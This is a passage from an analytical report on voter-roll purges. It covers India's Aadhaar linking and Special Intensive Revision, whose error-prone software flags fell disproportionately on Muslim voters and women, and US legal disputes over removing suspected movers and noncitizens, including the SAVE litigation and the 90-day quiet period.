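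The same figure can support the opposite conclusion, since officials found those entries without using Aadhaar. Comparing photographs can also produce false matches, but it can cover every entry that has a photograph, including the old entry of a voter who has moved away. Voluntary linking would miss that entry unless the voter had supplied an Aadhaar number for it.

Critics writing in The Wire argued in 2025 that linking would exclude eligible voters, threaten the secrecy of the ballot and still fail to produce accurate rolls. They also considered it compulsory in practice. Telangana is their best evidence of exclusion, but it shows the danger of filling in Aadhaar numbers by software and neglecting the home visits more clearly than any danger in using numbers that voters have supplied and confirmed. The government has done little to answer the critics on accuracy. When an opposition member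 asked in Parliament about linking, it gave no details of discrepancies found in the rolls, The Wire reported.

An accurate link would help an officer decide whether two entries belong to one person. It would not help with an entry that has no Aadhaar number, which might be a duplicate, or might belong to a dead voter or to an eligible one who relied on the commission's promise.

### Where linking stands

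On 18 March 2025 the Election Commission of India (ECI) met the home secretary and the head of the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar. In *Election Commission will take action as per Article 326* (2025), the ECI announced that technical talks with the Authority would begin soon. It acknowledged that Aadhaar establishes only identity and promised to link voter card numbers to Aadhaar in line with the 2021 amendment and the 2023 case. *Greater Kashmir* described the move as an apparent attempt to deal with duplicate voter card numbers.

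The talks did not lead quickly to linking, which the law ministry told Parliament had yet to start even after the Special Intensive Revision had begun. The revision form had an optional space for the Aadhaar number, and the dispute moved to what Aadhaar could prove in the revision. Roy reports in *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea* that in June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government and the ECI to respond to a petition to restrict Aadhaar to proof of identity. In July, voters in Telangana objected that they could not submit the revision form online without an Aadhaar-based electronic signature, Nizamuddin (2026) reports in *Aadhaar E-Sign for SIR Forms Stoke Voter Concerns*.

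In August 2026 Gyanesh Kumar told students and teachers in Lucknow that voter cards could not be linked to Aadhaar, according to a headline in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. That is a reversal of the plan he had announced 17 months earlier, although the 2021 amendment remains law and the commission has already collected hundreds of millions of Aadhaar numbers.

Support for linking does not follow party lines neatly. In October, Akhilesh Yadav, leader of the opposition Samajwadi Party, demanded it, arguing that the commission must leave no voter out and register nobody more than once, according to Hindustan Times' *Akhilesh Yadav demands linking of electoral rolls with Aadhaar* (2026). Four days later, a government minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, announced that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026)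 reports that he plans to use voter cards instead and warns that people removed from the roll could then lose their benefits too.

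## The software in India's Special Intensive Revision

While the plan to link voter rolls to Aadhaar stalled, the ECI began rebuilding the rolls state by state. In its Special Intensive Revision (SIR), which started in Bihar in June 2025, the ECI gave every registered voter a new form and left anyone who did not return it off the draft roll. In the second phase, which began that autumn, software also compared voters' answers with rolls from the early 2000s. In West Bengal it flagged more than 13 million people, most of them because two spellings of a name did not match.

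### New forms in Bihar

The SIR removed voters who did nothing, whereas routine list maintenance keeps an entry on the roll until an official finds a reason to remove it. The ECI said the revision was needed because the last intensive one dated from 2002–04 and people had since died, moved or registered twice, according to The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026).

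Bihar's voters had about a month to return their forms with documents proving their eligibility. The Reporters' Collective describes confusion and anger, and halfway through the month the ECI told its booth-level officers to collect the signed forms and accept the documents later. The draft roll, which the ECI built from the signed forms, came out in August 2025 and left off about 65 lakh (6.5 million) names. A missing name could belong to someone who had died or moved, or to a voter no officer had reached. Later that month the Supreme Court ordered the ECI to publish the missing names with the reason for each.

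### A link to the old roll

The second phase covered 12 states and territories, and the ECI reduced the paperwork. SabrangIndia's *ECI's announced nationwide SIR, will cover 12 States and UTs* reports that the new form had two extra columns where voters could identify their own entry on the earlier roll, or a parent's. The ECI calls this mapping, or progeny mapping when the link is to a parent or grandparent. Voters who made the link did not have to submit documents. Those who could not were "unmapped" and had to prove their eligibility at a hearing with one of 13 specified documents. Chief Election Commissioner Gyanesh Kumar said in October 2025 that "the burden of proof was shifting from the citizens to the database".

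This was a sensible concession in a country where many people have few documents, but it made a voter's place on the roll depend on a list more than 20 years old. People on the 2002 roll could cite their own entries, while younger voters had to rely on a relative's. A mistake in either the younger voter's record or the relative's could therefore count against the voter.

### How software read the 2002 rolls

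The Reporters' Collective reviewed internal records in West Bengal and interviewed election officials there. Its account of the process has five steps:

1. The ECI turned the state's 2002 rolls, most of which were in Bangla, into data files.
2. A program converted the Bangla names into English letters.
3. Booth-level officers typed in the details from the new forms, including the old entry to which each voter claimed a link.
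4. Software looked for that entry in the converted roll. If it found no entry, the voter was unmapped.
5. For voters with a link, software then checked whether the names, ages and family ties were plausible. If a check failed, it marked the voter as a "logical discrepancy".

Nobody has published a measure of how well the first two steps worked. A senior state-level officer told The Reporters' Collective, "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate". The ECI did not answer when the reporters asked whether it had tested the files.

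Suppose a 40-year-old voter, Rehana, names her father, Sheikh Abdul Rahman, who was 45 on the 2002 roll. In 2025 he would be 68, or 28 years older than his daughter. The Bangla numeral for 4 looks like an 8, so a program could read his age in 2002 as 85 and calculate that he was 68 years older than Rehana. It could also turn his name into "Sk Abdul Rehman". Rehana would then fail two tests although she had filled in the form correctly.

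Amartya Sen, the Nobel-winning economist, also received a notice because the database showed an age gap of less than 15 years between him and his mother. The Wire attributes this gap to a misread Bangla numeral 4.

The ECI admitted part of the problem in late December 2025, about two days after the first summonses went out. In a letter, the office of West Bengal's chief electoral officer told local officials that the 2002 rolls had not been fully converted, so the system had marked some voters as unmapped even though officers had found their links in the field. Prabal (2025), in *SIR row*, called this a rare admission. Officers could now check the printed roll and hold back summonses they had not yet served. The letter dealt only with unmapped voters, but the logical-discrepancy tests used the same converted files.

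### The logical-discrepancy tests

The ECI activated the tests weeks before the draft rolls were due. In Uttar Pradesh, lists of flagged voters appeared in the booth-level officers' app around 18–20 December without warning. An officer in Ghaziabad said he had finished the process and now had to start again.

The Supreme Court of India's order in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026) lists as logical discrepancies mismatched fathers' names, implausible age gaps between voters and their parents or grandparents, and more than six children linked to one person. The Reporters' Collective also describes a test for voters whose gender did not fit their name. It puts the largest acceptable age gap between parent and child at 45 years, but the court's order puts it at 50. The News Minute's *ECI has no record of what constitutes 'logical discrepancy' in SIR* reports that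 the ECI, replying to an information request, said it had no information on what counts as a logical discrepancy.

The Wire reports how many voters on a West Bengal list of 1.34 crore (13.4 million) failed each test, and National Herald's *Bengal SIR* does the same for a trimmed list of 91.46 lakh (9.15 million).

| Test failed | Longer list | Trimmed list |
|---|---|---|
| Name differs from the 2002 roll | 8.5 million | 5.1 million |
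| Too many voters linked to one parent | 2.36 million | 2.4 million |
| Parent too old (over 45 years' difference on the longer list, 50 or more on the trimmed one) | 1.93 million | 841,000 |
| Gender does not fit | 1.29 million | not given |
| Parent less than about 15 years older | 1.08 million | 475,000 |
| Grandparent less than about 40 years older | not given | 300,000 |

The figures in the longer list add up to more than 13.4 million because some voters, like Rehana, failed more than one test. Name mismatches made up more than half of each list.

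### Where the tests fail

The age tests assume that people don't have children very early or very late. The Wire cites a national health survey in which nearly 2% of women aged 15 in West Bengal had already begun having children. The Wire also found the most flags for young parents in districts with large tribal populations. A man who had a child at 51 would fail even under the looser limit.

The grandparent test is stricter than the parent test. If a woman had a daughter at 18, and the daughter had a child at 18, both mothers pass the parent test because 18 is more than 15. But the grandchild fails the grandparent test because the grandmother is only 36 years older. For the two rules to agree, the minimum gap between grandparent and grandchild would have to be 30 years.

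The test for large families flags the children, not the parents, so a family with seven children on the roll produces seven flags. The Wire pointed out that the test could flag the families of several leaders of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), including Home Minister Amit Shah, who is one of seven siblings.

Names caused the most flags because the software compared an automatic conversion from Bangla with the spelling each family uses in English. Members of the Oraon, a tribal community, mostly write one of their surnames as Xalxo, but the program converted the Bangla form to Khalkho. The two spellings score only 0.68 on the Jaro-Winkler scale, well below the 0.88 at which fastLink counts names as similar. Mohammed and its usual short form, "Md", score 0.59. Loosening the threshold would not help much, since one low enough to accept these names would also accept thousands of unrelated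 ones. A list of equivalent forms would help more. Booth-level officers already know, for example, that Sk means Sheikh and that a Chattopadhyay may also be a Chatterjee.

Some mismatches came from clerical errors. Faridul Islam, a fashion designer in Kolkata, lost his place on the roll because it listed him as "Fa. Ridul". He told The Star that he had voted 15 times. A woman named Sabera lost hers because the 2002 roll listed her as "Chabera".

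### The ECI's defence of the tests

Election officials in West Bengal said the number of flags was high because fake voters had attached themselves to real families. In The Siasat Daily's *West Bengal SIR*, they described an elderly voter with eight to ten supposed children, who turned out at the hearing to have only two. Another voter, aged 64, had two "sons" aged 60 and 59. Officials said both were fake voters who had linked themselves to him to avoid deletion.

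These cases show that the tests can find false links. They are also extreme, and a much looser limit would have caught them. The ECI told the Supreme Court that 8,682 people had more than ten voters linked to them, 50 had more than 20, and seven had more than 100. The Wire concluded that the ECI had flagged over 2.3 million people to find a few hundred instances of possible fraud. That comparison is unfair to the ECI because it compares a number of children with a number of parents. Even so, 8,682 parents with at least 11 claimants each account for at least 95,000 flagged voters, about 4% of the total for this test. Unless some parents had far more claimants than the figures suggest, a limit of ten would have spared most of the other 96% and still flagged the cases that are hardest to explain.

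### What was rule-based and what was machine learning

The software's tests are fixed rules like those Texas researchers and Crosscheck used. They subtract one age from another, count the voters linked to a parent, and compare names. News reports often call the software artificial intelligence, but none of these tests requires a program that learns from examples. The ECI has not said how the name comparison worked, though it may have allowed for small differences in spelling.

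Machine learning is more likely to be used in the first two steps, since programs that recognise printed characters or convert text between languages usually rely on it. Srinivas Kodali, the researcher who obtained the records of Telangana's Aadhaar matching, has said that the accuracy of the digitisation will be clear only when the ECI discloses its character-recognition algorithms.

Sabir Ahamed, founder of the Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, told Alt News he believed someone had given the system instructions such as "mark Muslim names for logical discrepancy". He offered no document or test of the software to support this. Even without such an instruction, the officially acknowledged rules could produce a large gap between communities.

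### The duplicate finder

From 2018, ERONET, the ECI's software for registration officers, included a machine-learning tool for finding voters registered more than once. It compared names, relatives' names, addresses and ages, and could also compare the photographs on voter cards. The ECI's 2023 manual told officials to run it on the whole roll before the 2024 general election, then visit the flagged voters and hold a hearing before deleting anyone.

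The ECI did not use the program in Bihar. In an affidavit of 24 November 2025, quoted by The Reporters' Collective, it explained that the results had been "variable", that many suspected duplicates had proved to be different people, and that it had last used the program in 2023. It preferred to have voters declare on the form that they held only one card, with a penalty for lying.

That explanation fits what is known about matching on names and ages, although the ECI published no error rates to support it. The alternative also had a weakness, because a person who had registered twice on purpose had no reason to admit it, and a local officer could see only the roll for one booth or constituency. The Reporters' Collective ran its own duplicate search on Bihar's final roll and found 14.35 lakh (1.44 million) suspected duplicates. Visits confirmed several, including a 19-year-old with two cards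 at the same address, but nobody has established how many of the total were real duplicates.

The ECI had told the Supreme Court that the program's flags were often wrong. Eight days after the affidavit, it switched the program back on, according to The Wire's account of a later investigation by The Reporters' Collective. Officials in Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal received the program without written instructions, and the ECI had dropped the manual's required visits, which would have caught the errors.

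### From a flag to a summons

The ECI told the Supreme Court that no notice in West Bengal went out automatically, because registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". Two officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. One person signing 4,000 notices in eight hours would have about seven seconds for each. A senior official in the state election office said officers opened the program, saw how many notices it had generated for a polling area, and gave the command to print them.

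The ECI at first let local staff ignore minor errors, and in early January it told the press that only 24 lakh (2.4 million) flagged voters would receive notices. It then changed course, and by 24 January the system had prepared more than 15 million summonses, officials had delivered 9.5 million, and three million people had attended a hearing.

Booth-level officers could have cleared many cases themselves. One in Kolkata said that half the voters summoned in his area would not have had to appear if the ECI had let him choose. Another had sent a notice to everyone on his list, even when the discrepancy was a single syllable, because he would "not risk it". Following the software was safer for officers, who could be blamed for leaving a fake voter on the roll if they dropped a flag.

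In February the Supreme Court handed the unresolved cases to serving and retired judges. Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* reports that the judges available would have needed about 80 days to finish, so the court suggested bringing in more from two neighbouring states. West Bengal was due to vote in late April.

### West Bengal's figures

Reports of the West Bengal revision give very different numbers, mainly because they count different stages.

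| Stage | Voters | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roll before the revision | about 76.6 million | Calculated from The Reporters' Collective's figure that 13.1 million flags were 17.11% of voters |
| Left off the draft roll of 16 December 2025 | 5.82 million | First deletions, mostly voters whom officers had marked as absent, moved or dead |
| Draft roll | about 70.8 million | The remainder |
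| Unmapped | 3.0–3.2 million | On the draft roll, but with no link to 2002 |
| Flagged as logical discrepancies, longer list | 13.1–13.6 million | On the draft roll, with a link that failed a test |
| Flagged as logical discrepancies, trimmed list | 9.1–9.5 million | The same group after the ECI had taken some cases off |
| Sent to the judges | about 6 million | Flagged and unmapped voters whose cases were still open |
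| Restored by the judges | about 3.2 million | |
| Deleted by the judges | about 2.7 million | |
| Other deletions after the draft | about 0.6 million | Calculated as the difference from the total |
| All deletions | 9.0–9.1 million | About 12% of the original roll |

The number of flags varied partly because the ECI kept changing the software while officials were using it. The Wire reports an early count of 16.3 million. The Reporters' Collective obtained a list from mid-December with 13.1 million names, and National Herald gives 13.6 million for the end of the form-filling stage. The Supreme Court's written order of 19 January also gives 13.6 million, although the state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026), reported that day that the judges had mentioned 12.5 million.

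The trimmed list existed by 2 January, more than two weeks before that order, so the two sets of figures are not simply earlier and later versions of one count. The trimmed list probably left out minor mismatches that local staff could ignore at the time. When the ECI stopped allowing this, notices went out to a group closer in size to the longer list.

The Star wrongly counts the six million people whose cases went to the judges among the nine million deleted. The judges restored more than half of those six million, and 5.82 million of the deleted voters had been removed before the hearings began. The two large groups of deletions, 5.82 million and 2.7 million, total 8.5 million. The remaining 0.6 million probably include voters whom officers removed after the winter hearings but before the judges took over.

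These figures set an upper limit on the tests' accuracy. Officials and judges deleted about 3.3 million voters after the draft. If all of them had been ineligible and on the longer list of logical discrepancies, 24% of the voters on that list would have been correctly flagged. The real share was lower, because some of the deleted voters were unmapped and some, like Faridul Islam, say they are eligible.

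The ECI cited a different ratio, telling the Supreme Court in April that the judges had rejected 47% of the cases they heard (Roy, 2026, *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*). That share is high, but it covers only cases that were still unresolved after months of hearings. It also includes voters who may have been eligible but failed to satisfy a judge in time. Tribunals in Kolkata had not yet heard their appeals.

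### Who was flagged

The first check, for a link to the 2002 roll, had found few problems in the districts with the most Muslim voters. Only 2.0% of voters in Murshidabad and 1.8% in Malda were unmapped. By The Wire's count, the share was about one in ten in the main constituencies of the Matuas, a Hindu community with roots in what is now Bangladesh. The logical-discrepancy tests reversed this pattern, and the new notices were concentrated in Murshidabad and Malda.

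The Wire found a correlation of 0.80 across districts (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) between the Muslim share of the population and the share of voters flagged for having too many siblings. In Murshidabad, Malda and Uttar Dinajpur, such flags were three times as common as in the state as a whole. These district-wide figures do not show which voters within a district the software flagged. Larger families in those districts would be enough to explain the result, though the rule would still burden those families.

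Alt News looked at individual voters. It digitised 1,281,764 records from six constituencies, of which 302,573 belonged to people whose cases had gone to the judges. Muslims were 51.7% of the voters and 92.6% of those under adjudication. About 42% of Muslim voters were in that position, compared with 3.5% of Hindu voters. Comparing voters within each constituency removes the effect of differences between places:

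| Constituency | Muslim share of voters | Muslim share of cases before judges | How many times as likely Muslims were to be there as other voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manikchak | about 50% | 97.4% | 37 |
| Samserganj | 82% | 98.8% | 18 |
| Mothabari | 69.5% | 97.4% | 16 |
| Baharampur | 26.9% | 61.6% | 4.4 |
| Bhabanipur | 22% | about 51% | 3.7 |
| Ballygunge | 54% | 76% | 2.7 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Indian voter rolls do not record religion, so Alt News must have inferred it, presumably from names. Six of the 294 constituencies also cannot represent the whole state. But the gap appears in all six, and errors in classifying names could not produce a gap as large as Manikchak's.

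The gap was smallest in Bhabanipur and Ballygunge, both in Kolkata. Ahamed said Kolkata was the only part of the state whose rolls were not in Bangla. If so, its voters' names did not need the conversion that caused so many false mismatches elsewhere, which may explain part of the difference. Human decisions also contributed, since these were the cases that officers had failed to settle at hearings. The figures show that the process as a whole affected Muslims much more severely, but they don't show how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from the officers, or that anyone intended the disparity.

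The Sabar Institute also found that women made up almost 62% of all deletions in the state, The Star reported. If women were about half of the roll, they were about 1.6 times as likely as men to be removed. The figure covers every stage of the revision, so it does not isolate the effect of the tests, and it is not adjusted for age. One cause, clear from individual cases, is that many Muslim women in Bengal use Khatun, Begum or Bibi as a second name, and clerks often swap one for another. Swapna Tripathy, who leads a domestic workers' union, was helping 222 women in one district appeal their deletions. Most were domestic workers, farm labourers and plastic recyclers.

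### The Supreme Court's remarks

On 9 February 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi told the ECI's lawyers in court that its software tools were too restrictive and were "eliminating natural differences" (LiveLaw, *West Bengal SIR*, 2026). Many Bengali men have Kumar as a middle name, he said, and the ECI was sending notices to people who had left it out. He also questioned the 50-year limit and objected to notices in families with five or six children. When a lawyer said the ECI asked no questions of voters with a proper link to 2002, the judge corrected him, saying those voters were also getting notices.

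At a hearing of a petition by Mamata Banerjee, then the state's chief minister, Chief Justice Surya Kant told the ECI, "Please send notices carefully", according to Moneylife's *Send Name Discrepancy Notices Carefully*. The judges did not stop the tests. Bawa (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Dismisses Plea Challenging 'Logical Discrepancy' Category Applied By ECI* that on 16 February the court refused to hear a challenge to the logical-discrepancy category. The judges' remarks are weighty criticism of the rules, but the court had not examined the software or received a measurement of its errors.

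### The tests in other states

In January 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) dealt with about 1.16 crore (11.6 million) notices in Tamil Nadu, some of them for logical discrepancies. The court's record contradicts Justice Bagchi's remark in April that the ECI had drawn up a logical-discrepancy list only in West Bengal.

Madhya Pradesh had the highest known share of voters flagged. The Reporters' Collective obtained a list from mid-December 2025 with 2.35 crore (23.5 million) names, 41% of the state's voters, compared with 17% flagged in West Bengal. The ECI has not published what happened to the voters on the list. According to The Reporters' Collective, officials across the states stopped trying to check everyone the software had first flagged. A voter's risk therefore depended less on the share of people flagged in their state than on what officials did next. West Bengal was unusual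 in sending six million cases to judges.

### The third phase

The ECI began a third phase on 14 May 2026 in 16 states and three territories with 36.73 crore (367 million) voters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Mother of Democracy* (2026). By then the revision had removed about 60 million names. According to ANI's *ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* (2026), the ECI says that several home visits protect eligible voters and that officials delete an entry only after verifying that the voter has died, moved, registered twice or cannot be found.

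The third phase's draft rolls left off another 61.5 million people, of whom only 11.1 million had died, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026). Maharashtra accounted for 20.6 million of them, according to Free Press Journal's *The SIR Raises Many More Questions* (2026).

Newspapers have reported different national totals for removals across all three phases. Amar Ujala gave 11.8 crore (118 million) on 24 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, Muhammed (2026) reported 13.37 crore (134 million) in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. The most likely reason for the difference is that the higher figure includes people whom officials restored after the draft rolls of the earlier phases. Both totals include figures from third-phase draft rolls, which can still change.

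Delhi provides the best evidence so far on how often the tests are wrong. Of the 9.75 million people on its draft roll, the software flagged 1,934,243 for logical discrepancies, about one in five. In late September the ECI told officers to collect documents from these voters, and booth-level officers went to their homes, so nobody had to attend a hearing. IANS's *Delhi SIR* (2026) reports that by 28 October officials had cleared 98.05% of them for the final roll, and the rest were still waiting for a decision. If the clearances were correct, at most about 2% of the flags were right. Officers may have accepted weak documents, but even if one in ten clearances was wrong, nearly nine in ten flags would still have been false.

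The difference between Delhi and West Bengal, where judges removed almost half of the people whose cases reached them, probably has more to do with the procedure than with the voters. In Delhi, officers visited the voters and settled most cases during the visit.

Unreturned forms put far more people in Delhi at risk of removal than the software did. Delhi had 14.5 million registered voters before the revision, and 4.76 million of them, nearly a third, did not return a form, so officers listed them as absent, moved, dead or duplicate. The city has many tenants, and officials had to arrange special camps for people whose neighbourhoods the authorities had demolished. By early December officials had restored 66,749 names and postponed the final roll to 22 December, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). On 5 December, Hindustan Times' *Over 4 million Delhi citizens likely to be left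 out* (2026) reported that 4.1 million people were still off the list and had two days left to come forward.

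## Notice, burden of proof and appeal

A wrong flag does no lasting harm if somebody corrects it before the voter next needs to vote. Whether that happens depends on who has to prove what, how long the voter has to respond, and what officials may conclude if the voter doesn't respond. American and Indian law differ on these points, and both countries' highest courts were still ruling on them in late 2026.

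### Suspected movers in the United States

The NVRA gives its most detailed protection to voters who may have moved. In the invented town, the software flagged Tom Reed because he had forwarded his post to his daughter's house for a winter. If she lives in another county, his election office must follow these steps:

1. The office mails Tom a card, with return postage paid, that asks whether he has moved. It must use forwardable mail, so the card should reach him at his daughter's house.
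2. If Tom replies that he still lives at his old address, he stays on the roll. If he confirms in writing that he has left the county, the office can remove him at once.
3. If he doesn't reply, the office can mark him as inactive, but he can still vote. A poll worker may ask him to affirm that he lives at the address on the roll, and must then let him vote.
4. If he neither replies nor votes by the day after the second federal general election, the office can remove him.

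The wait lasts about two to four years, depending on when the office mails the card. For a card mailed in October 2026, the elections of November 2026 and November 2028 count. For one mailed that December, the wait runs until November 2030.

The Act has no such procedure for deaths or criminal convictions. If the software pairs Anna Brown with her dead namesake, federal law does not require the office to send her a card or wait before removing her, although some states write to the household. The office can remove her in the last week before an election, because the quiet period does not cover deaths. A voter wrongly matched to a death or conviction record therefore has less federal protection than one whose address looks out of date.

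### What an unanswered card proves

Ohio mailed the card to people who had not voted for two years, and removed those who neither replied nor voted over the next four. The challengers in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* argued that this broke the NVRA's ban on removing people for not voting. The Supreme Court upheld Ohio's process 5–4 in 2018. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Act forbids states to remove people solely for not voting, and that Ohio also relied on the unreturned card. The majority did not decide whether Ohio's process was a good way to identify people who had moved.

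According to Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent, Ohio sent about 1.5 million of the cards in 2012. Some 60,000 people replied that they had moved and 235,000 that they had not, while more than a million did not reply. About four out of five people who answered were still at their old address. That ratio may not hold for those who did not reply, since people who have moved may be less likely to answer, but the replies give little reason to treat silence as a sign of a move. The majority answered that Congress had chosen the card and must have thought that a failure to return it had some value as evidence.

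Under the appeals court rulings against Indiana in 2019 and 2021, a state must hear from the voter directly, or send the notice card and wait, before it removes a suspected mover. A match with another state's roll can replace neither. Indiana lost although its evidence of a move was probably better than Ohio's, since most of the Crosscheck pairs that researchers could check were real duplicates. Ohio won because it sent the card and waited. For suspected movers, the courts have enforced the procedure but have not required a state to show how often the voters it flags have actually moved.

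### Citizenship flags and the last resorts

The NVRA does not list noncitizenship among its grounds for removal. States treat a registered noncitizen as someone who was never eligible and remove the person under state law, usually within weeks. Texas gave flagged voters 30 days to prove that they were citizens, and Virginia allowed 14 days in 2024. Voters who don't respond can lose their registration even if they haven't missed an election.

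A shorter process makes sense because a noncitizen who stayed on the roll for two more federal elections could vote unlawfully in both. But the short deadline also applies to citizens whom SAVE flags in error, and some of them cannot fix the record that caused the error. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes a naturalised citizen in Virginia who knew that the Social Security Administration still listed them as a foreigner. The voter tried to correct the entry before the November 2025 elections but failed.

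One last resort for voters who discover at the polls that they have been removed is a provisional ballot, which the Help America Vote Act lets anyone cast if they declare that they are registered and eligible. This works for a voter who was mistaken for a dead person if a clerk can see that the two are different people. It works less well for a naturalised citizen whose file still contains an old green card, who may have to find a naturalisation certificate and deliver it within days.

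The other option is same-day registration, which lets a removed voter register again and vote on the same visit. Fewer than half of the states offer it on election day. Elsewhere registration closes earlier, and federal law allows a deadline of up to 30 days before the election, so a voter removed in October may have no way to register again in time to vote in November.

### Whether the quiet period covers noncitizens

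The National Voter Registration Act requires states to finish "any program" to "systematically remove" ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. This quiet period exists because errors are harder to fix shortly before an election. The Act exempts corrections to records and removals for death, criminal conviction, mental incapacity or at the voter's request. These exemptions do not mention noncitizens, and courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether the ban covers removals of suspected noncitizens.

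The leading case began in 2012, when Florida compared its roll with driver's licence records and later with SAVE. Karla Vanessa Arcia and Melande Antoine, two citizens whom the first search had wrongly identified as noncitizens, sued along with several organisations. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), a federal appeals court held 2–1 that the quiet period had barred the program. The majority reasoned that "any program" is a broad phrase and that Congress had listed the exceptions it wanted. It added that a state may still remove a noncitizen at any time based on information about that individual.

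A serious argument for reading the 90-day ban narrowly rests on the Act's list of grounds for removal. If that list were complete, a state could never remove a noncitizen who had registered by mistake, even in a year without an election, and hardly anyone thinks Congress intended that. Those who read the ban narrowly conclude that both the list and the ban concern people who were once eligible and have since moved, died or lost the right to vote. The *Arcia* majority replied that the two provisions can have different scopes, so the ban can cover noncitizens without protecting them for the rest of the year.

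On 7 August 2024, exactly 90 days before the presidential election, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered daily checks of the voter roll against licence office records that marked people as noncitizens. Anyone flagged received a letter giving them 14 days to affirm their citizenship. President Biden's Justice Department and voting rights groups sued. Virginia responded that it was following a 2006 state law, that each case began with information the person had given to the licence office, and that a wrongly removed citizen could use same-day registration.

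On 25 October a federal judge found that the program was systematic and ordered Virginia to restore about 1,600 people. An appeals court largely left the order in place. On 30 October, six days before the election, the Supreme Court suspended the order, with Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissenting. The 1,600 stayed off the roll unless they registered again. Because the majority gave no reasons, lower courts could not tell whether it doubted that the quiet period covers noncitizens, thought Virginia's checks were individual, or objected only to a late change in the rules.

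### The lawsuit over SAVE

The League of Women Voters, EPIC and several citizens sued over the rebuilt SAVE system in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block it that November because the plaintiffs had not shown they faced irreparable harm. On 22 June 2026, after full argument, she set the new system aside. She held that Homeland Security had no legal authority to build it, that the system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and that the department had adopted it arbitrarily.

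Part of the ruling concerned public notice. The Privacy Act requires an agency to give 30 days' notice and invite comments before it uses personal records in a new way. Homeland Security published its notice on 31 October 2025 and declared it effective that day, after states had submitted tens of millions of queries.

In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, Sooknanan (2026) refused on 8 July to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised two new arguments too late. It had originally argued that immigration laws allowed the agencies to share the data. After losing, it added that SAVE discloses nothing confidential when it merely confirms a match, and that the Social Security file rests on the original 1935 law, while the confidentiality rule covers records kept under laws passed since October 1990.

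On 4 September the D.C. Circuit also refused a suspension, by two votes to one. The majority found that the plaintiffs were likely to suffer harm, pointing to Texas, where officials had made citizens among the League's members prove their status and had cancelled some of their registrations. It rejected the government's argument that any harm came from the states, reasoning that the states' reaction was predictable because they check their rolls in SAVE intending to act on the results.

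The Supreme Court, however, suspended Sooknanan's ruling on 25 September, 39 days before the midterm elections. The suspension lasts until the appeal ends and the justices have dealt with any further petition, according to the docket of *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. States could therefore use SAVE again for the midterms, although no higher court had finally decided whether the system is lawful.

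### One-by-one removals after a bulk search

The Supreme Court issued its order during the quiet period, which had begun in early August. *In SAVE ruling, Supreme Court signals path to weaken key protection* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the majority relied on the period in two ways. It wrote that the ban on systematic removals "limits the potential impact" of restoring SAVE. It also counted the government's inability to make "individualized inquiries" while SAVE was blocked as a reason to suspend the block. The justices did not decide whether a removal that starts with a bulk search counts as individual.

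The Trump administration has argued that removals based on federal record matching can count as individualized. In a lawsuit over Georgia's voter file, the Justice Department said the quiet period would not stop the state from acting on particular names sent by the federal government. In August 2026, Homeland Security officials told Nevada's election office that the department had "kind of already completed the systematic part" by comparing the state's voters with federal records. Nevada would only review the resulting names, which an official called "an individualized process".

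The wording of the Act gives this argument some support, because the ban applies to a state's programs and the federal government is not a state. *Arcia* also allowed removals based on individual information, so an official who receives a credible tip about one voter can act on it even when an election is near. Those who want noncitizens off the rolls can also argue that a person who was never eligible loses nothing by being removed.

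However, a bulk search produces the same kinds of evidence and error for everyone on its list. If a state could avoid the ban by having another agency run the comparison, the ban would do very little. The reason for the quiet period applies whichever office runs the software. Suppose a state receives 1,000 flagged names 60 days before an election, and 220 belong to citizens, the 22% share that the Bipartisan Policy Center found. The state mails each person a letter with a 30-day deadline. If half of the citizens reply in time, the state removes the other 110 about 30 days before the vote, when registration may already have closed.

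A fairer test is whether the official has evidence about the voter beyond the match. An individual inquiry should be able to clear a voter, as Nevada's review did for every voter it covered. Sending a form letter and then cancelling the registration is not much of an inquiry, even if a clerk processes each letter separately. By this test, Virginia had a stronger case than Homeland Security when a voter had recently told the licence office that they were not a citizen, but not when the office held only an old immigration document.

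Judges have not yet ruled on the administration's theory. By late September, the Justice Department had lost 25 straight district court cases over its demands for states' full voter files, Rivas reports, but those rulings did not address the quiet period.

### The Arizona case

The Supreme Court can settle much of this in *Republican National Committee v. Mi Familia Vota*, set for argument on 8 December 2026. According to Democracy Docket's *An easy voting case the Supreme Court could still get dangerously wrong*, the two questions are whether Arizona can demand documents proving citizenship from people who register for federal elections, and whether it can remove suspected noncitizens from the rolls within 90 days of a federal election. Marc Elias, who wrote the article, founded the site, and his law firm represents Mi Familia Vota, a Latino voting organisation. He notes that the Justice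 Department first challenged Arizona's laws and has now changed sides.

*The quiet period has protected countless voters in recent years* (Rivas, 2026) summarises the voting groups' argument that the quiet period protects eligible voters caught up in large removals when there may be little time to correct the government's mistakes. News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026) describes such removals as a key goal of the Republican Party. If the Supreme Court holds that the quiet period does not cover noncitizens, the dispute over individual inquiries will lose most of its importance for citizenship checks, because a state could run its whole roll through SAVE in September and remove people in October. If the court holds that it does cover them, the meaning of "systematic" will matter more.

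### How India deletes a name

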